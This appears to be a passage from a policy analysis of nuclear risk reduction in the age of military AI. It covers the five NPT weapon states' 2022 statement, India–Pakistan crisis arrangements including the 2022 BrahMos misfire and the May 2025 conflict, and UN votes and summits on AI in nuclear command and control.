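The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Since 2009 their diplomats have met in a joint process that produced the nuclear glossary that encouraged the Brookings–Tsinghua group. In January 2022 their leaders affirmed, in a statement published by the White House, that a nuclear war cannot be won. The Shenzhen declaration therefore repeated a position that all three of its signatories had endorsed less than five years earlier.

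The 2022 text is more detailed than the Shenzhen one. The five governments said their "foremost responsibilities" were to avoid war with each other and reduce strategic risks. They repeated that they did not aim their nuclear weapons at each other or any other state. Each also said it intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons.

The statement does not mention AI. Its promise about unintended use is the most relevant part, because it could cover a launch based on a false alarm from faulty software. But each country carries out its own measures, and the statement gives the others no right to ask about them. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later, and its leaders then made repeated nuclear threats, which damaged confidence in the statement and made it harder for the five to work together.

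The five do not share a commitment on AI. The United States, Britain and France promised human control over the whole process of using nuclear weapons, while at Lima, China accepted human control only over the decision to use them. The five could adopt the Lima sentence together, which would bring in Russia and require nothing more of the other four. This would give them a common text to quote, but with the same gaps as the original.

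The United States says it tried to restart wider discussions in 2026. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in April that it had given Russia, China and the five-state group "detailed proposals" on initial steps. The subjects he named were transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomatic sources could not confirm that the United States had delivered anything in writing. Yeaw did not list AI, though risk reduction could include it.

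Transparency may become harder even among allies. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing its size, VietNamNet reports. Peskov said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks with Washington. The five-state process is the existing forum that includes Britain, France and China, but any member can block a joint text.

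### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are outside the five-state process because neither has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They share a long land border, and a ballistic missile could cross it and reach a major city in minutes. Over several decades they have built a small set of official arrangements to avoid misunderstandings:

| Arrangement | Since | What it does | What it leaves out |
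|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the heads of military operations | 1971 | Lets two serving generals discuss incidents and ceasefires | Political decisions, which need approval from above |
| Ban on attacking nuclear facilities | Signed in 1988 | Commits both countries to exchange lists of these sites every 1 January | Other military targets; checks on whether the lists are complete |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests | 2005 | Gives the other side advance warning of a test | Cruise missiles and drones |

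All of these are Track 1, and they have lasted. The governments have exchanged their lists every year since 1992, through wars and long periods without normal diplomatic relations. The exchange requires little trust because it happens on a fixed date, needs only one document from each side and does not depend on a meeting. It does not make nuclear sites safe, because a missile guided by mistaken software could still hit a site on the list.

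In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, exposing a gap in the other arrangements. The missile crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. It carried no warhead, but Pakistani officers could not have known that while it was in the air. India acknowledged the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. No AI was known to be involved, but Pakistan faced the same problem that an AI failure would create, with an unexplained weapon in its airspace and no call from the country that had launched it.

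#### What the May 2025 conflict showed

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the next four days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles, artillery and many drones, and India hit several Pakistani airbases.

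The military hotline was available throughout, but it could not end the fighting until both sides were willing to stop. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said that after the first strikes he had tried to explain India's reasons to his Pakistani counterpart, who refused to discuss them and warned of a severe response. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani general called him, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly. American diplomats were calling both capitals, so the armies probably used the hotline to settle the details, and it was probably not the only reason they stopped.

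Nuclear signals were also hard to read. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. An Indian officer could have taken the announcement as a warning, a mistake or an attempt to get Washington's attention. Software that analysed public statements could have flagged the announcement as preparation for nuclear use, and a commander would have needed to know about the denial before acting on the alert.

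Drones add to the danger because sending one across a border seems less serious than sending a pilot, so governments may do it earlier in a crisis. Air defence crews then face many small targets at once, and may let software sort real attacks from decoys because they can't examine each track. A drone that lost its radio link and flew towards a nuclear site would look the same on radar as one sent there deliberately.

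#### Retired officers and the question of AI

Indians and Pakistanis have met unofficially since at least 1991, when the Neemrana Dialogue began bringing together former officials and scholars. The Ottawa Dialogue, which the Track 2 scholar Peter Jones has led from the University of Ottawa, includes retired generals, diplomats and nuclear specialists from both countries. Such groups can meet in a third country when the two governments restrict visas, as they often do after an attack. The participants know each other's military procedures well, and many once handled the same hotline or worked for those who did.

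Experts from the region have discussed AI in Track 2 talks. In 2019 SIPRI held a workshop in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on how AI could affect nuclear risk in South Asia, and published the resulting essays in 2020. Participants in such workshops can learn about the technology and compare national views, but the workshops don't give either army a procedure to follow when a drone malfunctions.

The official arrangements would need only small additions to cover such a case. The two armies could instruct their heads of military operations to report a stray missile or drone immediately, whatever the cause, and extend the 2005 notices to tests of cruise missiles and long-range drones. India might hesitate because it also prepares for war with China, and Pakistan could pass the notices on to the Chinese. A report of a stray drone would also help only if the general who received it believed it, which he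 might not have done on 8 May 2025.

### Votes and declarations on military AI

Multilateral forums give states such as India and Pakistan a formal voice. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of using AI in the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding and pass by majority vote, so states without nuclear weapons can adopt a text that the states with most of the weapons reject.

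The American vote probably does not mean that the United States wants to automate nuclear launch, given the 2022 pledge. The Trump administration is wary of anything resembling global governance of AI, and a UN text could lead to demands for reports or restrictions on early-warning software. Russia has long argued that talks on autonomous weapons belong in an expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, so Russia can block a result there.

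The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. GZERO Media reports that the organisers of the 2024 summit in Seoul excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. This may have made agreement easier and avoided rewarding Russia for the war. But it also meant that Russia, which has the most nuclear warheads, did not have to either accept the summit's text on human control or publicly explain a refusal.

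At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain and France, endorsed the declaration, compared with 60 of about 100 in Seoul. China again declined, as did the United States, which had supported the Seoul text under Biden. Endorsing it might have given officials from the two countries, which are now negotiating with each other about AI, some shared language on testing and responsibility.

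These votes are a poor guide to how a country runs its nuclear forces, because endorsing a declaration requires little of a government. They are more useful for showing which forums a government is prepared to work in. China, for example, declined the Seoul text but accepted the Lima statement two months later.

### Whether two-state talks should come first

The case for starting with two states rests partly on that experience. Two governments can tailor a promise to their own weapons and discuss secrets they would never share with 100 delegations. Talks between the United States and China also produced the agreement on an incident channel. If the two countries worked out a good format for reporting AI accidents, others could copy it, as the founders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue hoped, and avoid repeating years of argument over definitions.

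India and Pakistan have fought more recently than any other two nuclear-armed states, and they would have less time between a launch and an explosion. These facts call into question the argument's assumption that the first pair has the most urgent problem. India and Pakistan might also find an American or Chinese format unsuitable, since their crises tend to begin with an attack by gunmen and continue on land, while American planners worry mostly about ships and aircraft. North Korea and Israel are not part of the five-state process or the Shenzhen summit, and any rule the three leaders made would not apply to them.

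Smaller states have reason to distrust rules they had no part in making. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, said of the Shenzhen summit that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). He was referring to the leaders' attack on international courts, but his criticism also applies to nuclear risk. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University defended the summit in Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability*, but he too wrote that coordination among major powers is not enough and that countries directly involved in an issue must be heard.

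Both views are partly right, because they concern different kinds of agreement. Only the United States and China can make promises about their own nuclear command, and including more countries would probably slow those talks. India and Pakistan would have to agree between themselves on how to handle a stray drone over Kashmir, and they already have the hotline they would need. Neither negotiation depends on the other, so there is little reason to finish one before starting the other.

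China and the United States could still help. A proposal from NTI's 2025 workshop is that the country with closer ties should lead each unofficial approach. Chinese experts would then speak to Pakistanis and American experts to Indians. But India regards China as a rival and as Pakistan's main arms supplier, and would suspect any scheme that Beijing had helped to design. A neutral host such as the Ottawa Dialogue would avoid that suspicion but would have less influence over the two armies.
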